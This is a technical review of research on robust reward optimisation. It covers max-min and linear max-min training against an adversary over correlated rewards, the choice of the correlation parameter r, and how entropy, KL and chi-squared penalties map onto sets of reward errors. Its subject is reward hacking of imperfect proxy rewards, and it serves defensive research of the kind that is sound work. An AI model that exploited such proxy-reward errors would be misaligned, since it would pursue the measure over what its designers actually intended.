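On the language model task, they also trained a policy on the average of five reward models. The resulting policy's true return was 16.12, slightly above the reference policy's 15.97 and below max-min's 16.32. They conclude that an ensemble alone is not enough. But all five models came from the same pretrained network, and averaging is a simple way to combine their scores, so the result is weak evidence about how well the best ensemble could do.

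### When the features are known

The set of all correlated rewards includes many that no designer would consider plausible. A designer who knows which features matter, but not how much, can restrict the adversary to weighted sums of those features with non-negative weights. These rewards must still meet the same conditions on correlation, mean and standard deviation.

This linear version no longer has a complete closed form. The algorithm first combines the features into uncorrelated features of equal scale, which makes the best weight for each easy to compute. It then solves numerically for three multipliers, one for each condition. The method requires the weights on the combined features to be non-negative, but such weights can still imply a negative weight on an original feature, which the designer's condition rules out.

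Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the linear version in two tasks where the proxy's features were wrong or incomplete. In Traffic, the proxy used speed where the true reward used commute time. In Pandemic, the proxy left out political cost. The table shows the worst score over weighted sums of the proxy's features, then the worst score over weighted sums of the true reward's features.

| Method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
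|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO* | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

With the proxy's features, only linear max-min has positive scores, so only it would be certain to beat the reference policy if those features were right. With the true reward's features, neither guarantee holds. Linear max-min also loses its advantage over ordinary max-min in Traffic, though not in Pandemic. Its true returns were still good, at −675 in Traffic and −9.9 in Pandemic, both better than ordinary max-min's.

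The adversary's weights can also help the designer find features missing from the proxy. In Pandemic, the adversary put its largest weight against the linear policy on political cost, the feature the proxy left out. However, it could do so only because the evaluation included that feature.

### Choosing r

A designer who doesn't know the true reward also doesn't know r, its correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained a policy for each r from 0.1 to 0.9 and say they kept the one with the best worst-case score. Unlike ORPO's tuning, this selection doesn't require the true reward.

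The scores are not comparable, though, because each policy is scored against the adversary for its own r, and a higher r makes the adversary weaker. The same Tomato policy scores −1.66 against the adversary for r = 0.1 and −0.05 against the one for r = 0.9. At r = 1 the adversary has no choice of reward, and the score is just the proxy gain. A search that included r = 1 could therefore select training on the proxy alone, which the method is meant to prevent.

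The rule still worked well within the tested range. In all four tasks with full results, the policy with the best score had the highest or second-highest true return of the nine. Only 13 of the 36 max-min policies in those tasks beat the reference policy's true return, and in Traffic only those with r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did, so the choice of r mattered a lot.

In Tomato, a good score did not guarantee a high true return. The policy trained with r = 0.1 and the policy in the main results had similar scores, −1.34 and −1.37, but their true returns were 0.13 and 8.24. The reference policy's true return was 5.96. The stated rule also does not lead to the reported choice of r = 0.4, which ranks seventh of nine by score and first by true return, while r = 0.2 has the best score. The policy for r = 0.4 seldom visits unfamiliar pairs, so it would rank first by score if each such visit had a reward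 below about −300, but the reported scores leave those visits out.

Estimating r from data would be better. If people can supply the true reward for some of the reference policy's state-action pairs, the designer can compute the sample correlation and a confidence interval. For example, with 100 independent pairs and a sample correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. The cautious choice is to use the lower end, which raises the minimum proxy gain needed to guarantee an improvement from 0.80√χ² to 0.89√χ².

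Liu, Sun and Zheng also suggest minimising the largest regret over r, which would compare each score with the best achievable for the same r. This would make comparisons between the scores fairer, but they leave it to future work.

### Which reward errors a penalty covers

ORPO's penalty has the same effect as an adversary, although ORPO doesn't train one. Suppose an adversary can subtract from the reward any function Δ(s, a) in some set. The policy's worst-case utility is then its ordinary utility minus the largest average that any Δ in the set has over the policy's visits. This average depends only on the policy, so it acts as a penalty.

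Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka argue in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) that the argument also works in reverse, with each convex penalty in common use corresponding to a set of reward errors. Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), show that a bonus for randomness also protects against an adversary who changes the reward. Brekelmans and colleagues bring such results together in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) and extend them to a family of divergences that includes KL. They find that the worst reward error for the optimal policy matches its advantage function, so the adversary cancels whatever made one action look better than another.

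The sets follow from standard duality formulas. In the table, P is the normalised proxy, and the entropy bonus corresponds to its set up to a constant.

| Training term | Errors Δ that the adversary can subtract |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus with weight α | In each state, exp(Δ/α) averages at most 1 over all actions, weighted equally |
| KL penalty on actions with weight β | In each state, exp(Δ/β) averages at most 1 over the reference policy's actions |
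| ORPO's penalty λ√χ² | Over all the reference policy's visits, Δ has mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most λ |
| Max-min | As for ORPO with λ = √(1 − r²), but Δ has no correlation with P, and the adversary subtracts it from rP |

At the weights developers often use, an entropy bonus protects against only small errors in the reward. With ten actions and a weight of α = 0.01, the adversary can lower the reward of any one action by at most 0.01 · log 10, or about 0.023.

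The KL penalty allows larger errors for actions that the reference policy rarely takes, but the limit grows slowly as actions become rarer. With β = 0.1, the adversary can lower the reward of a one-in-a-million answer by at most 1.4. Under ORPO's χ² penalty with r = 0.6, it can lower the reward of the same answer by about 800 standard deviations. A developer who expects a reward model to be badly wrong about rare answers therefore has a reason to prefer χ². If the errors are small everywhere, χ² may prevent useful improvements.

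The entropy and KL sets also limit errors in each state separately. Neither set includes an error that lowers the reward of every action in a state by the same amount. The proxy in the insulin simulator has roughly this kind of error, because it ignores the harm of a dangerous glucose level whatever dose the policy gives next. The two χ² methods cover such errors because their limit applies to all states together. Liu, Sun and Zheng say this also keeps the adversary from making every state as bad as possible at once.
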